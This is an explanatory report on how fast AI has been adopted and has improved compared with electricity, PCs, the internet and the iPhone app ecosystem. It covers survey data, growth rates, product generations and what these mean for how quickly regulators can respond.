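# The speed of AI progress compared with earlier technologies, and what it means for regulation

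## What is being timed when technologies are compared

People often compare the speed of artificial intelligence (AI) with that of earlier technologies in speeches, official reports and writing on regulation. They usually contrast the decades or years that electricity or the internet took to reach some milestone with the months or weeks that an AI product took. Many then argue that lawmakers cannot keep up. The figures are often sound, but they measure different intervals. One writer counts the years until a billion people use a technology, another counts the days between two product launches, and either number could fall without the other changing.

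### The claim in its public versions

"The internet took 15 years to reach a billion people," António Guterres, Secretary-General of the United Nations (UN), said as he opened a conference on AI governance in Geneva on 6 July 2026. "AI got there in two" (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). A scientific panel that the UN General Assembly had set up presented its first findings the same day and warned that safeguards were failing to keep pace, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026).

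The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) uses a different measure for each of the three technologies it compares. Electricity took decades to reach most households. The World Wide Web took about 15 years to bring the internet to a billion users. ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022, reached 100 million users in two months.

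An older version of the comparison uses the same measure for each technology, the time taken to reach 100 million users. Tekla Emborg's *The EU's Pacing Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) gives four and a half years for Facebook, two and a half for Instagram and two months for ChatGPT. Devex's *AI is a genuine opportunity for the international community* gives three years for the internet. The result depends heavily on the number of users chosen. ChatGPT reached 100 million users 18 times as fast as the internet, while on Guterres's figures AI reached a billion seven and a half times as fast. A reader who compares the panel's 15 years directly with its two months gets a factor of 90, but the 15 years is the time taken to reach ten times as many users.

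The starting points also differ. The panel counts its 15 years from the Web, although computer networks are older. Guterres gave no starting date for AI, and the panel calls AI a moving target because the term has shifted from symbolic programs to machine learning to today's generative systems. A fair comparison must count the years from the same stage of each technology, such as its first usable product.

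Other comparisons don't involve users. Jamal Khan writes in *Velocity Shock* that what once took years of design, funding and building now takes "weeks or even days". He is timing the path from an idea to a product on sale. Shrivastava reports in *Speed to safety* that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested that AI might have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed. That claim is about how fast whole economies change. If the Industrial Revolution lasted about eighty years, as the usual dates of 1760 to 1840 imply, a change ten times as fast would still take eight years.

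The UN panel writes that AI is "not simply another emerging technology", but some scholars question how different it is from earlier ones. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor regard AI as normal in the sense that electricity and the internet are, and transformative as both were. They contrast this with views that treat AI as something like a separate species. In their view, the history of earlier technologies is a reasonable guide to AI, provided that the comparison covers the same part of each technology's history.

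### Four intervals

The first of these stretches runs from a breakthrough to a usable product, and its end point depends on what counts as usable. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, owned a Palm Treo, an early smartphone, around 2003. In The Next Web's *Sam Altman says AI still has not had its iPhone moment*, he says that most of what the iPhone needed already existed then, but the product idea was missing. Apple released the iPhone in 2007. Someone satisfied with the Treo would put the end of this stretch around 2003, about four years earlier than someone who was waiting for the iPhone. Altman thinks AI is now at the Treo stage, with the technology in place but no product that has completely changed how people use computers, and he calls this mostly a product failure.

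A second interval runs from the product to mass use, and its length also depends on the endpoint chosen. The panel says electricity took decades to reach most households. Guterres, in the same speech in which he compared AI with the internet, said it took a century and added that electricity "is still arriving". Both can be right, since he had in mind the places that get a technology last. He said penicillin took decades to reach the villages that needed it most.

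Two terms distinguish the early and late parts of this spread. Adoption is the share of people or firms that use a technology at all, however lightly. Diffusion is the slower spread of the technology into routine work, including the reorganisation this needs. A person who asks a chatbot one question a week counts towards adoption, and the United Nations panel puts the number of weekly users of conversational AI at over a billion. A hospital that rebuilds its record-keeping around AI is an example of diffusion. The panel uses "adoption" more strictly, to mean integrating AI into workflows and decisions, which requires new skills, usable data and changed business processes. Two authors can therefore report very different levels of adoption for the same product while agreeing on the facts.

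The third interval is the time between one product generation and the next. Apple releases new iPhones about once a year. People sometimes use generations to measure other kinds of progress. In a passage that Simon Willison reproduced on his blog in November 2024, the technologist Matt Webb described a programming job that generative AI had cut from four days to 20 minutes, and equated the saving with about ten years of Moore's Law, under which chips double in power every eighteen months to two years. His estimate is right if chips double every eighteen months. Four eight-hour days are 1,920 minutes, so the job went 96 times as fast, and a 96-fold increase at that rate takes just under ten years. But Webb's figure comes from one job, whereas a faster chip speeds up nearly every program that runs on it.

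The fourth interval is the time between one level of capability and the next. Capability here means what a model can do in tests, as distinct from who uses it. Researchers measure it with benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems on which they score models. On Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 questions designed to be hard for AI, the panel records a rise in the top score from 8% to 45% in 16 months. No score can pass 100%, so once every good model scores near the top, a benchmark can no longer separate a very capable model from a better one. Researchers therefore also measure how long a task a model can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. The panel cites a finding that this length has doubled every four to seven months for certain software tasks.

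### Releases and rates of growth

Reports that AI advances arrive in weeks usually concern frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the best capability available at their date. These reports count releases, but a release date shows only when a developer made a model available, not what the model does better or by how much. On 1 September 2026 the AI company Anthropic launched Fable 5.1, and two days later OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra. Mint's *Was this really a watershed week in the history of AI?* describes people on social media who greeted each launch as historic. The launches came from different companies, and neither company had gone from one generation to the next in two days. Shagun Ohri, who runs an AI infrastructure firm, told the newspaper that she asks of every release which capability became materially better.

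Releases can also lag behind capability. The Hindustan Times column *Will the AI frenzy add up to anything?* notes that the leading laboratories have advertised since April 2026 that they are holding back research models as too dangerous to release. A count of releases during such a period would understate what the laboratories can do.

Even with good measurements of capability, a claim about the speed of progress depends on the shape of the growth. Suppose a model can complete tasks that take a skilled person one hour, and its successors improve in one of three ways.

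| Growth | Start | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: one hour more each year | 1 hour | 2 hours | 3 hours |
| Exponential: doubles every 12 months | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours |
| Shrinking doubling time: 12 months, then 8, then 4 | 1 hour | 2 hours | 8 hours |

After a year the three cases are identical, so an observer with two measurements could not tell them apart. Linear growth adds the same amount in each period. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor, so its doubling time, T, is constant, and a quantity that starts at x reaches x · 2^(t/T) after time t. Small differences in T have large effects. The panel's range is four to seven months. With a doubling time of four months, task length grows eightfold in one year and 64-fold in two, compared with a little over threefold and about elevenfold if doubling takes seven months.

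Steady exponential growth is easy to mistake for acceleration. In the second row of the table, the doubling time is constant, but going from one hour to two takes twelve months, from two to three takes seven, and from three to four takes five. With this kind of growth, equally spaced milestones arrive sooner and sooner, so people who observe that each AI milestone comes more quickly than the last may be describing ordinary exponential growth.

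A shrinking doubling time is a stronger claim, and it cannot hold indefinitely. On the schedule in the table, the doubling after the four-month one would have to take no time at all. The theory behind the claim, as Ramez Naam describes it in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, is that each generation of AI could build a better successor faster than the previous generation did. Naam is sceptical, and estimates that this feedback would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. There is some evidence that the doubling time has shortened. *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* (Linch, 2026) reports that the research organisation METR examined evidence from Anthropic's internal systems and found that AI capabilities advanced twice as fast in 2026 as over the previous year and a half. If the growth is exponential, doubling its rate halves the doubling time,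 but a single drop is also compatible with a faster trend whose doubling time stays constant.

### Response time

Regulators' response time is the time from a change in the technology to a rule, standard or safeguard that deals with it. It covers noticing the change, gathering evidence, agreeing on a measure and bringing it into force.

Part of the delay in regulation is deliberate. The American Academy of Actuaries' *The Pacing Problem Unplugged Part 1* explains that regulators often wait for more clarity because a premature rule may regulate too much or too little. Gail Slater, speaking as US Assistant Attorney General for Antitrust, warned that early rules can limit the direction of innovation across a young industry. But regulators who wait face what the UN panel calls an evidence dilemma, because by the time the evidence for a decision exists, it may be too late to make it.

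Write I for the interval between consequential changes in a technology and R for the response time. The worry about regulation is then that

I < R.

When this holds, the technology changes again before the authorities have dealt with the previous change. They risk setting rules for conditions that no longer exist, a risk that The Daily Economy's *Regulating Yesterday's Market* describes in competition law. The inequality is one way to state precisely the pacing problem, the claim that technology changes faster than the law and ethics meant to govern it. Whether it holds depends largely on which changes count as consequential. A change is consequential if it alters what a sensible rule would require, and many releases don't.

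When I is shorter than R, whether the authorities fall further behind depends on how many changes they can work on at once. Suppose a consequential change arrives every six months (I) and each response takes eighteen months (R). If the authorities can work on several changes at once, three are always awaiting a response, and the lag stays at eighteen months. If they have to finish one response before starting the next, they deal with only two of the six changes that arrive in three years and four of the twelve that arrive in six, so the backlog grows from four to eight.

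Some changes need no new rule. *Britain Is Moving Too Slowly for the Age of AI* describes how users of image tools from Elon Musk's company xAI made illegal deepfakes, including some of minors. Within weeks, the company had blocked the tools from undressing people in images, and California's Attorney General and Ofcom, the British communications regulator, had both opened investigations. An investigation is not a remedy, but neither authority needed a new statute to open one.

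Developers or governments may also delay deployment until the safeguard is ready. The Hindustan Times columnist reports that the US executive branch has reviewed proposed model releases since June 2026. The UN panel observes that leading developers have begun to restrict models that exceed certain risk thresholds. It adds that the developers set those thresholds themselves, without external verification, so outsiders cannot easily judge how much time the restrictions add for preparing safeguards.

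In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) define a gap G as the consequential capability of AI systems minus society's capacity to control them. G increases if capability grows faster than control, but they point out that neither quantity has an agreed scale and that an increase in G does not by itself show that control is inadequate. Existing safeguards may still have a comfortable margin while the gap widens, and a gap that stays the same may already be unsafe.

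The public comparisons therefore leave open which intervals have shortened, when measured between the same stages for each technology, and which ones matter to a regulator. A regulator may have years to deal with a harm that grows with the number of users, but far less time to deal with one that a single capable model makes possible.

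## How long earlier technologies took to reach their users, and how AI compares

The closest we have to a like-for-like comparison of adoption comes from US surveys. In 1984 the US Census Bureau began asking workers whether they used a computer for their job. Forty years later the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming asked a national sample almost the same question about generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video in response to prompts. Readers can therefore compare the new figures with those for the personal computer (PC) and, with some adjustment, the internet.

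### Surveys of American users

In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) report on 5,014 survey responses from August 2024. The respondents were aged 18 to 64 and came from the online panel of Qualtrics, a commercial survey company. Because the panel isn't a random sample, the economists set targets for age, education, income and other characteristics, then weighted the answers to match the government's monthly labour survey. Respondents first read a definition of generative AI, with ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney as examples. Those who had a job and had heard of the technology then answered "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" and a second question about use outside work.

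In that survey, 39.4% of respondents used generative AI for some purpose, and 28% of workers used it for their job. The economists measured each technology's adoption from what they regard as its first mass-market product. They chose the IBM PC of August 1981 for PCs, ChatGPT in November 2022 for generative AI, and April 1995 for the internet, when the US National Science Foundation shut down its own network and restrictions on commercial traffic ended. By this count, AI reached 39.4% after about two years, compared with 20% for the internet after two years and 20% for PCs after three, the earliest year with PC data. According to the St. Louis Fed's summary, also titled *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, the internet took about five years to reach AI's level and PCs took about twelve.

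Most of AI's lead over the PC came from use outside work. At work the two were close, with 28% of workers using AI in its second year and 25% using a computer in the PC's third year. The economists have twice revised their comparison of the two at work. In 2024 they called the rates similar. In a revised working paper, *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, they wrote that AI had spread as fast as the PC. In the version that *Management Science* published in 2026, they say it spread faster.

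Bick, Blandin and Deming have since raised their estimates. Their quarterly tracker, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, now gives 44.6% for the third quarter of 2024, about five points more than their first estimate for August of that year. For use at work, FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* shows 33.3% for the same quarter, compared with the original 28%. A revision of that size is enough to put AI ahead of the PC rather than level with it, so small gaps between the technologies don't mean much.

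The gap with the internet is larger. Overall use of generative AI has risen in every quarter since the tracker began and reached 61.8% in the second quarter of 2026, three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared. The internet took six or seven years from April 1995 to reach 60%. AI adoption shows no sign yet of levelling off. The latest quarterly rise, 3.9 percentage points, was as large as any in the series.

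### The choice of starting date

Generative AI models existed before ChatGPT, just as PCs existed before the IBM PC. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) divides the history of each technology into three stages: a breakthrough, a first usable product, and a product that sets the mass standard. For electricity, the breakthrough was Edison's lamp and his Pearl Street power station (1879 to 1882), and the first usable product was the transmission line from Niagara Falls in 1896. For computing, the stages were the microprocessor in 1971, the first home computers from Apple, Commodore and Tandy in 1977, and the IBM PC in 1981. For AI, they were the image-recognition network AlexNet in November 2012, OpenAI's language model GPT-2 in February 2019, and ChatGPT.

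By these dates, AI did not arrive unusually fast. AI and computing each took six years to go from breakthrough to usable product, while electricity took fourteen. AI and computing then took about four more years to produce a mass standard.

Esposito and Zhang count each technology's age from its first usable product. The table gives their figures, with ages in years.

| Technology and starting date | Use at work | Use at home | Use by firms |
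|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity (1896) | – | About 40% of dwellings at year 26 | Electric motors supply a tenth of factory power at year 8 |
| PCs (1977) | 25% of workers at year 7, 37% at year 12, 46% at year 16, 56% at year 26 | About 40% of households at year 22 | – |
| Internet (1995) | 16% at year 2, 26% at year 5, 42% at years 6 and 8 | About 40% of households at year 5 | – |
| Generative AI (February 2019) | 33% at year 5, 45% at year 7 | 39% to 45% of adults at years 5 and 6 | 24% of employers at year 7, counting AI of any kind |

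Seven years after GPT-2, AI has spread much further than the PC had at the same age, and about as far as the internet had. Esposito and Zhang conclude that AI has spread quickly at work, but that this pace has a precedent.

The columns mix units. The home figures count dwellings for electricity, households for PCs and the internet, and individual adults for AI. The AI range also seems very close to the rate Bick and colleagues report for any use, whether at work or at home. The rate for use outside work was 32.7% in August 2024, so the table may overstate AI use at home.

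The figure of 45% at work is also somewhat uncertain. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* compares several American surveys of generative AI at work. The surveys by Gallup and the Bick group show use rising towards 50%, but Jonathan Hartley and his co-authors report a decline.

The tie with the internet also depends on the choice of starting date. Esposito and Zhang date AI and the PC from the first usable product instead of the first mass-market one, which makes both about four years older. But they leave the internet's starting date at 1995, the year Bick and colleagues chose as its mass-market date. An earlier date for the internet is easy to defend. The Norwegian internet researcher Gisle Hannemyr uses 1989, when the first commercial providers began to sell access in the United States, and he lists candidates as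 early as 1964, when Paul Baran invented packet switching, the method the internet uses to move data.

The next table shows how long each of the three technologies took to reach roughly 45% of American workers, counting from each type of starting date. The end point is the first survey near that level.

| Start of the clock | PC (46% in 1993) | Internet (42% in 2001) | Generative AI (45% in 2026) |
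|---|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough | 22 years, from the microprocessor (1971) | 37 years, from packet switching (1964) | 13½ years, from AlexNet (2012) |
| First usable or commercial product | 16 years, from the first home computers (1977) | 12 years, from the first commercial providers (1989) | 7 years, from GPT-2 (2019) |
| Mass-market product | 12 years, from the IBM PC (1981) | 6 years, from the opening to commercial traffic (1995) | 3½ years, from ChatGPT (2022) |

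AI is fastest in every row. It is level with the internet only if we compare its seven years from GPT-2 with the internet's six years from 1995, which come from different rows. If the internet of 1989 was too hard to use to count as a product for the public, the same objection applies to GPT-2, which mainly interested researchers and programmers. By contrast, anyone with the money could buy an Apple II in 1977.

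The size of AI's lead depends heavily on the starting date. AI reached this level in a little over half the internet's time when counting from the mass-market products, and in about a third of the time when counting from the breakthroughs, whose dates are the most open to dispute. None of the rows supports a claim that adoption time has shrunk from decades to weeks.

### Firms

Companies have adopted AI more slowly than their employees. The Census Bureau asks a large sample of American employers about AI in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey. According to Esposito and Zhang, 3.7% of employers used AI to produce goods or services in September 2023 and 10% did in October 2025. The Bureau then changed the question to cover AI in any business function. The first result under the new wording, a month later, was 17%, and most of that seven-point jump probably reflects the new question. By October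 2026 the figure had reached 24%.

The figures for firms and workers differ partly because people can use a chatbot at work without waiting for their employer to buy one. Bick and colleagues found higher use in large firms than in small ones, but the difference was far too small to explain the gap between their figures and the Census Bureau's. They infer that many people use generative AI in firms that have not officially adopted it.

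Workers whose employers encourage them to use generative AI are still much more likely to use it. In the 2024 survey, 27% of workers reported such encouragement, and 83% of them used it, compared with 7% of workers who reported no encouragement. This doesn't prove that encouragement causes use, since firms may be more likely to promote the tools when their staff already like them.

Generative AI has nonetheless spread through business faster than earlier kinds of AI. Bick and colleagues cite research that found fewer than 6% of American firms using machine learning, computer vision or language processing in 2017, about five years after AlexNet. They suggest that generative AI spread faster because its makers aimed it at consumers. Older AI tools went mainly to firms, which had to choose them, pay for them and fit them into existing systems.

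In a survey of senior executives in seven countries, conducted between May and July 2026 and reported by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, only a net 4% of firms expected to start using AI within three years. American firms reported the highest current use, and firms in Mexico and South Africa the lowest.

### Other countries

The American data are unusually good, but they come from a rich country that adopts most technologies early. Watanabe (2026, *Is the education gap in generative AI use smaller than the internet's*) used European Union surveys of people aged 16 to 74. In 2025, 32.7% of them had used generative AI in the previous three months. For each country, Watanabe looked for the year when the share of people using the internet was similar to the share using generative AI, and found one within five percentage points in 16 of 35 countries.

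Generative AI reached its 2025 level of use about three years after ChatGPT's release. In the same 16 countries, the internet reached similar levels between 2003 and 2010, eight to fifteen years after 1995. In Greece, 44.1% of people used generative AI in 2025, close to the 44.4% who used the internet in 2010. Austria's 39.4% for AI matches its internet use in 2003, and Turkey's 17.2% is closest to its figure for 2005.

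That comparison probably overstates AI's lead for Europe as a whole, because most of the countries without a match adopted the internet early. In Germany, Denmark, Sweden and the Netherlands, for example, internet use was more than five percentage points above AI's 2025 rate in the first year with complete data. The surveys began in 2002, too late to show when those countries passed that rate.

In the matched countries, AI had also spread more evenly between people with more and less education. The median gap in use between the two groups was 28.6 percentage points for AI, compared with 56.4 points for the internet when overall use was similar. Watanabe warns that the size of this difference depends on the method. When he accounted for the educational make-up of the population, the gap for AI was only about ten points smaller than the internet's, and he could match no more than eight countries.

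Studies of technology adoption across countries over much longer periods, including Comin and Hobijn (2010), are cited by Bick and colleagues for the findings that better technologies spread faster and that the speed and intensity of adoption correlate strongly with economic growth. As with earlier technologies, early data show that AI use rises with national income. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) divides each country's share of conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, by its share of the world's working-age population, so a score of 1 means average use. Singapore scored 4.6 and Canada 2.9, while India scored 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. These figures cover only one company's product, and people in India or Nigeria may favour others.

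### Fifty million users, and a hundred million

People were comparing how quickly technologies gained users before ChatGPT existed. According to the best-known early comparison, radio took 38 years to reach 50 million people, television took 13 and the internet took four. Gisle Hannemyr investigated where these numbers came from in *The Internet as Hyperbole* (2003).

The earliest example Hannemyr found was a graph in a 1997 report on internet retailing by the investment bank Morgan Stanley. In April 1998 the US Department of Commerce put the graph's three numbers into a sentence. Newspapers and magazines repeated them within days, and a report for the European Commission copied them that October. Morgan Stanley's figures described the United States, but later writers applied them to the whole world or to Asia. One writer attributed them to Bill Gates, an attribution Hannemyr could not verify.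 A witness cited them in evidence to the British House of Commons when arguing for urgent support for online business.

The numbers were also wrong. Morgan Stanley's graph showed about 50 million radio users in the United States in 1960, or 28% of the population, but Hannemyr used census records to estimate around 149 million. The Commerce Department also compared an estimate of internet users worldwide with radio and television audiences in only one country.

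Hannemyr then made his own comparison for the United States. He counted from when each technology settled into the form the public came to know. For radio, this was when the first commercial station appeared, and for the internet, when the first commercial providers did.

| Millions of US users | Telephone (1878) | Radio (1920) | Television (1945) | Internet (1989) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 5 years | 0.6 | 17 | 16 | 6.1 |
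| After 10 years | 0.9 | 56 | 80 | 79 |

The internet, radio and television each passed 50 million users in under ten years, while the telephone took about 43 years. The population was smaller when radio and television were spreading, and measured as a share of the population, the internet was behind both. Hannemyr counted everyone in a connected household as a user. He thought this inflated the internet's numbers more than radio's, so a stricter count would make the internet look even slower by comparison.

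Hannemyr's correction had little effect on the story's popularity. A 2004 article in *Communications of the ACM*, a leading computing magazine, cited his paper as showing that the internet had spread far faster than earlier media. Hannemyr says on his website that his paper shows the opposite, and he wonders whether the article's writers read past the abstract.

The claim that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, which the United Nations panel repeated in July 2026, has some of the same weaknesses. Those users were spread worldwide, and 100 million people are little more than 1% of the world's population. When American radio passed 50 million listeners, around 1930, they made up about two-fifths of the country. A count of users also doesn't measure how many of them came back.

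Surveys show that ChatGPT's early growth was rapid by historical standards but took much longer than two months. Bick and colleagues cite a Reuters online survey from April 2024, almost a year and a half after the launch, in which 18% of US respondents used ChatGPT at least once a week. The share was below 10% in Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan and the United Kingdom. In Bick and colleagues' own survey in August 2024, 28.5% of working-age Americans said they used ChatGPT, compared with 16.3% for Google's Gemini.

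### Why AI spread quickly

ChatGPT could gain users so quickly because nearly all of them already owned what they needed. Appel and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, say people have adopted AI fast because it is useful for many different things, it runs on existing digital infrastructure, and they can use it by typing or speaking, without special training. They add that continued improvement in the models probably strengthens all three reasons.

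Earlier technologies required new infrastructure or equipment before people could use them. Power companies had to run lines to each building, and American farm households got electricity more than thirty years after the cities did. Families in the 1980s had to buy an expensive computer and learn to operate it, and most American homes did not have one until about twenty years after the IBM PC came out. People could try ChatGPT by opening a web page, or later an app, on a device they already had. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab notes that many AI tools also cost little or nothing to use.

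The survey evidence fits this explanation. AI's lead over the PC in the Bick group's first survey came mainly from use outside work, which the economists attributed to differences in portability and cost. The two technologies spread at similar rates at work, where the employer had usually paid for the computer and price was less of an obstacle to the individual user.

AI has therefore spread quickly partly because it runs on PCs, smartphones and internet connections that took decades to reach people. The internet had a smaller advantage of the same kind. By Hannemyr's count, it gained about eight million existing subscribers when the online services CompuServe, America Online and Prodigy connected to it in 1994 and 1995. A future technology that needs new equipment in every home, such as a household robot, would not spread as quickly as AI.

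### Occasional use and daily use

Free access also makes it easy to try a product once and forget it. Someone who asked a chatbot for a poem in 2023 can truthfully say in 2026 that they have used AI. Surveys that ask whether people have ever used a tool therefore give the highest figures. The European surveys limit the question to the last three months. The Bick group's main question, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?", doesn't specify a period, so respondents decide whether occasional use counts.

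Far fewer people use generative AI every day than use it at all. In August 2024, 39.4% of working-age Americans said they used it, 32% had used it in the previous week, and only about 11% had used it every day. The daily share is still low. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab puts adoption at 62% in May 2026 and reports that nearly 90% of users use the tools every week, but only a quarter use them every day. So about 55% of adults use AI weekly, and 15% or 16% use it daily.

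Daily use of generative AI at work has grown more slowly than weekly use. In late 2024, 27% of workers had used it for work in the previous week and 10% had used it every workday, according to the *Management Science* version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*. By November 2025, weekly use had risen to 35.2% but daily use only to 12%, according to figures from the same survey programme published by Worklytics, a company that sells workplace analytics. By the second quarter of 2026, weekly use had reached nearly four in ten workers, according to Poleg's *Using Generative AI, and Saving Time With It*.

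Use is also uneven among people who do the same work. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed workers four times between August 2025 and May 2026. They showed each worker the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which ones the worker performed, and which of those with the help of generative AI. More than 20% of workers used it in four out of five occupations, but more than 70% did in only one out of six. Use did not exceed 70% for any single task. The economists call this adoption "widespread but shallow", and it is one reason why economic effects lag behind the adoption figures. They estimated earlier that generative AI assisted with between 1% and 7% of all American work hours in late 2024.

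People who use AI only lightly now may use it more over time. Bick and colleagues found that people with more experience of generative AI used it for more tasks, and that people whose jobs included tasks well suited to AI were more likely to use it for their other tasks too. They think workers may make the effort to learn the tool once, where its benefits are clearest, and then extend it to the rest of their work. If so, daily use should keep rising even after nearly everyone has tried AI. It is too early to tell from their surveys, which have included the questions about tasks only since August 2025.

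## Product generations and app ecosystems

Adoption figures count every version of a technology together, but its makers keep replacing the product while people are still taking it up. A family that bought its first PC in 1995 got a machine several generations newer than the IBM PC of 1981. Much of what people do with a phone also depends on apps from outside developers, who need tools, a way to reach customers and a reason to take part, so an app ecosystem grows at its own rate.

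### What sets the interval between generations

A phone maker has several jobs to finish before it can sell a new model. Engineers design the device and its software. Suppliers make the moulds, dies and fixtures that shape the parts and hold them during assembly, and the factory does trial runs before it builds up stock. Because the phone sends radio signals, it also needs a regulator's approval. Then the maker has to get the phone into shops, often by agreement with mobile networks, and persuade people to replace one that still works.

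When Steve Jobs, then the head of Apple, unveiled the first iPhone on 9 January 2007, he said he had looked forward to the day for two and a half years. American sales began on 29 June, according to *Steve Jobs debuts the iPhone* (2012). The wait was partly for approval from the Federal Communications Commission, which Jobs expected to take a few months. Apple planned to start selling the phone in Europe in late 2007 and in Asia in 2008 (Apple, 2007).

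Development can take longer than the interval between generations, because a company can work on several models at once. If each model takes L months to develop and the company starts one every g months, it releases one every g months and has L/g in progress on average. With 30 months of development and one launch a year, that is 2.5 models. A company can therefore release models more often by hiring more teams, without developing any one model faster, provided that customers will buy that often.

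The table gives dates for three product lines. The PlayStation dates are for the first release in any country. The Windows series starts with Windows 95 and leaves out Windows Me, a short-lived home version from 2000.

| Product line | Release of each generation | Gap between generations |
|---|---|---|
| Apple iPhone | June 2007, July 2008, June 2009, June 2010, October 2011, then every September from 2012 to 2025 except 2020 (October) | 11 to 16 months |
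| Sony PlayStation | December 1994, March 2000, November 2006, November 2013, November 2020 | 5¼ years, 6⅔ years, 7 years, 7 years |
| Microsoft Windows | August 1995 (95), June 1998 (98), October 2001 (XP), January 2007 (Vista), October 2009 (7), October 2012 (8), July 2015 (10), October 2021 (11) | Between 2¾ and just over 6 years |

None of the three product lines has sped up steadily. Apple has released new iPhones about once a year, even though most people keep a phone longer than that, because it can sell each new model to owners of much older ones. The gap between PlayStation generations has grown. Studios need years to develop games for a new console and want millions of people to own it when they finish. Sony earns much of its money from games, so both it and the studios have reasons to keep a generation going.

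Microsoft took more than five years to follow Windows XP with Vista, even though Windows needs no moulds or radio certificate. A large operating system takes a long time to write and test, and businesses must check that their own programs still run before they upgrade. From 2015 Microsoft sent Windows 10 users major updates over the internet, about twice a year for most of the next six years. Users got new features more often in that period, although a count of named versions alone would suggest that Windows had slowed down.

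### Whether computer models became shorter-lived

In a 1994 article, *Are Product Life Cycles Really Getting Shorter?*, Barry Bayus, a marketing professor at the University of North Carolina, found little firm evidence that products were becoming obsolete ever faster, although many people in the computer trade believed this in the 1990s. He then analysed the lifetimes of desktop computers introduced between 1974 and 1992. Companies were not systematically shortening the lives of products within their own lines, according to *PC Product Lives Getting Shorter?* (1998), a summary by INFORMS, which published the study. Bayus also found several generations of technology on sale at once, which suggested to him that some customers chose an older one, perhaps because it cost less.

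New products can appear more often because more companies are launching them, even if each product stays on sale as long as before. Suppose every computer manufacturer replaces its model once a year and the launches are evenly spaced. With four manufacturers, a new computer appears every three months. With 52, one appears every week, but each still stays on sale for a year. Launches by competing AI companies add up in the same way.

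*Beating the Clock* (1999), an article in *California Management Review*, makes the opposite claim. It says that the life cycle of a PC fell from about a year in the mid-1980s to about three months in 1999. It also cites Michael Dell, the founder of Dell Computer, who said that the cost of materials was falling by 50% a year in 1998. At that rate a part loses almost 6% of its value in a month, so a manufacturer with a large stock of old models loses money quickly.

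Both accounts may be right, because Bayus's data end in 1992 and a sharp change could have come later in the decade. But the article's two figures are only an illustration, while Bayus tested for a trend across many models.

The length of product cycles may depend more on competition than on the era. Copeland and Shapiro (2010), in *The Impact of Competition on Technology Adoption*, compared Apple with the makers of IBM-compatible PCs. The PC makers adopted new technology more often, had shorter product cycles and cut their prices more steeply over each cycle. Apple was the only seller on its platform, while customers who wanted an IBM-compatible PC could choose among many brands. In their model, this difference in competition is the main cause of the difference in speed. If so, cycles can lengthen again when competition weakens, even if the underlying technology keeps improving at the same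 rate.

### From the first iPhone to a million apps

An app ecosystem depends on a device, programming tools for outsiders, a store, developers who write apps, and users who install them. For the iPhone, Apple's announcements give dates for most of these.

At first Apple let outsiders offer only web-based apps, citing privacy and compatibility concerns, according to techpartner.news' *Apple unveils iPhone 2.0 software*. In October 2007 Jobs promised a developer kit by the following March. Apple released a test version on 6 March 2008, just over eight months after the iPhone went on sale, and announced the App Store the same day (Apple, 2008). Developers knew by then that they would set their own prices and keep 70% of sales, that Apple would have to approve each app, and that the App Store would be the only outlet.

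More than 100,000 developers downloaded the iPhone software development kit (SDK) in four days (Apple, *iPhone SDK Downloads Top 100,000*, 2008). By 9 June, downloads had passed 250,000 (Apple, *iPhone SDK Downloads Top 250,000*, 2008).

TechRadar's *Apple App Store hits one billion landmark* dates the opening of Apple's App Store to 11 July 2008, when the second iPhone also went on sale. Apple's *iPhone App Store Downloads Top 10 Million in First Weekend* (2008) reported more than 800 apps in the store. Apple sold a million of the new phones in three days, compared with 74 days for the first model, according to MacRumors' *Apple Sells 1 Million iPhones, 10 Million Apps Downloaded in First Weekend* (2008). The new phone was on sale in 21 countries, while the first had launched in one, so demand does not explain all of the difference.

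Apple's App Store passed a billion downloads in nine months. When Apple announced this in April 2009, the store held more than 35,000 apps (Apple, 2009). By July it had 65,000, and Apple had more than 100,000 developers in its programme (Apple, 2009). The store took far longer to reach a million apps. Apple (2013) announced that total, along with 60 billion downloads, on 22 October 2013, more than five years after the store opened. These figures do not show how many apps people kept using, because a download shows only that someone installed an app.

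### AI's app platforms

In AI, developer tools came before the popular product. In June 2020, about two weeks after publishing the paper on its language model GPT-3, OpenAI gave selected developers access to the model through an application programming interface (API). An API lets a developer's program send text to the model on OpenAI's servers and receive the answer. Developers could build on GPT-3 almost two and a half years before ChatGPT existed. OpenAI counted more than 300 apps using GPT-3 by March 2021, and in October 2025 it said four million developers had built with its technology.

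OpenAI has had more trouble bringing outside services into ChatGPT itself. In March 2023, less than four months after the chatbot's launch, it announced plugins, which let ChatGPT use services such as the travel site Expedia. It withdrew them in the spring of 2024. By then it was promoting GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users could customise with instructions and files. When it opened the GPT Store in January 2024, users had created more than three million GPTs in two months. Apple's store took over five years to reach its first million apps, but a GPT can consist of a paragraph of instructions, and OpenAI's count included GPTs that their makers never shared.

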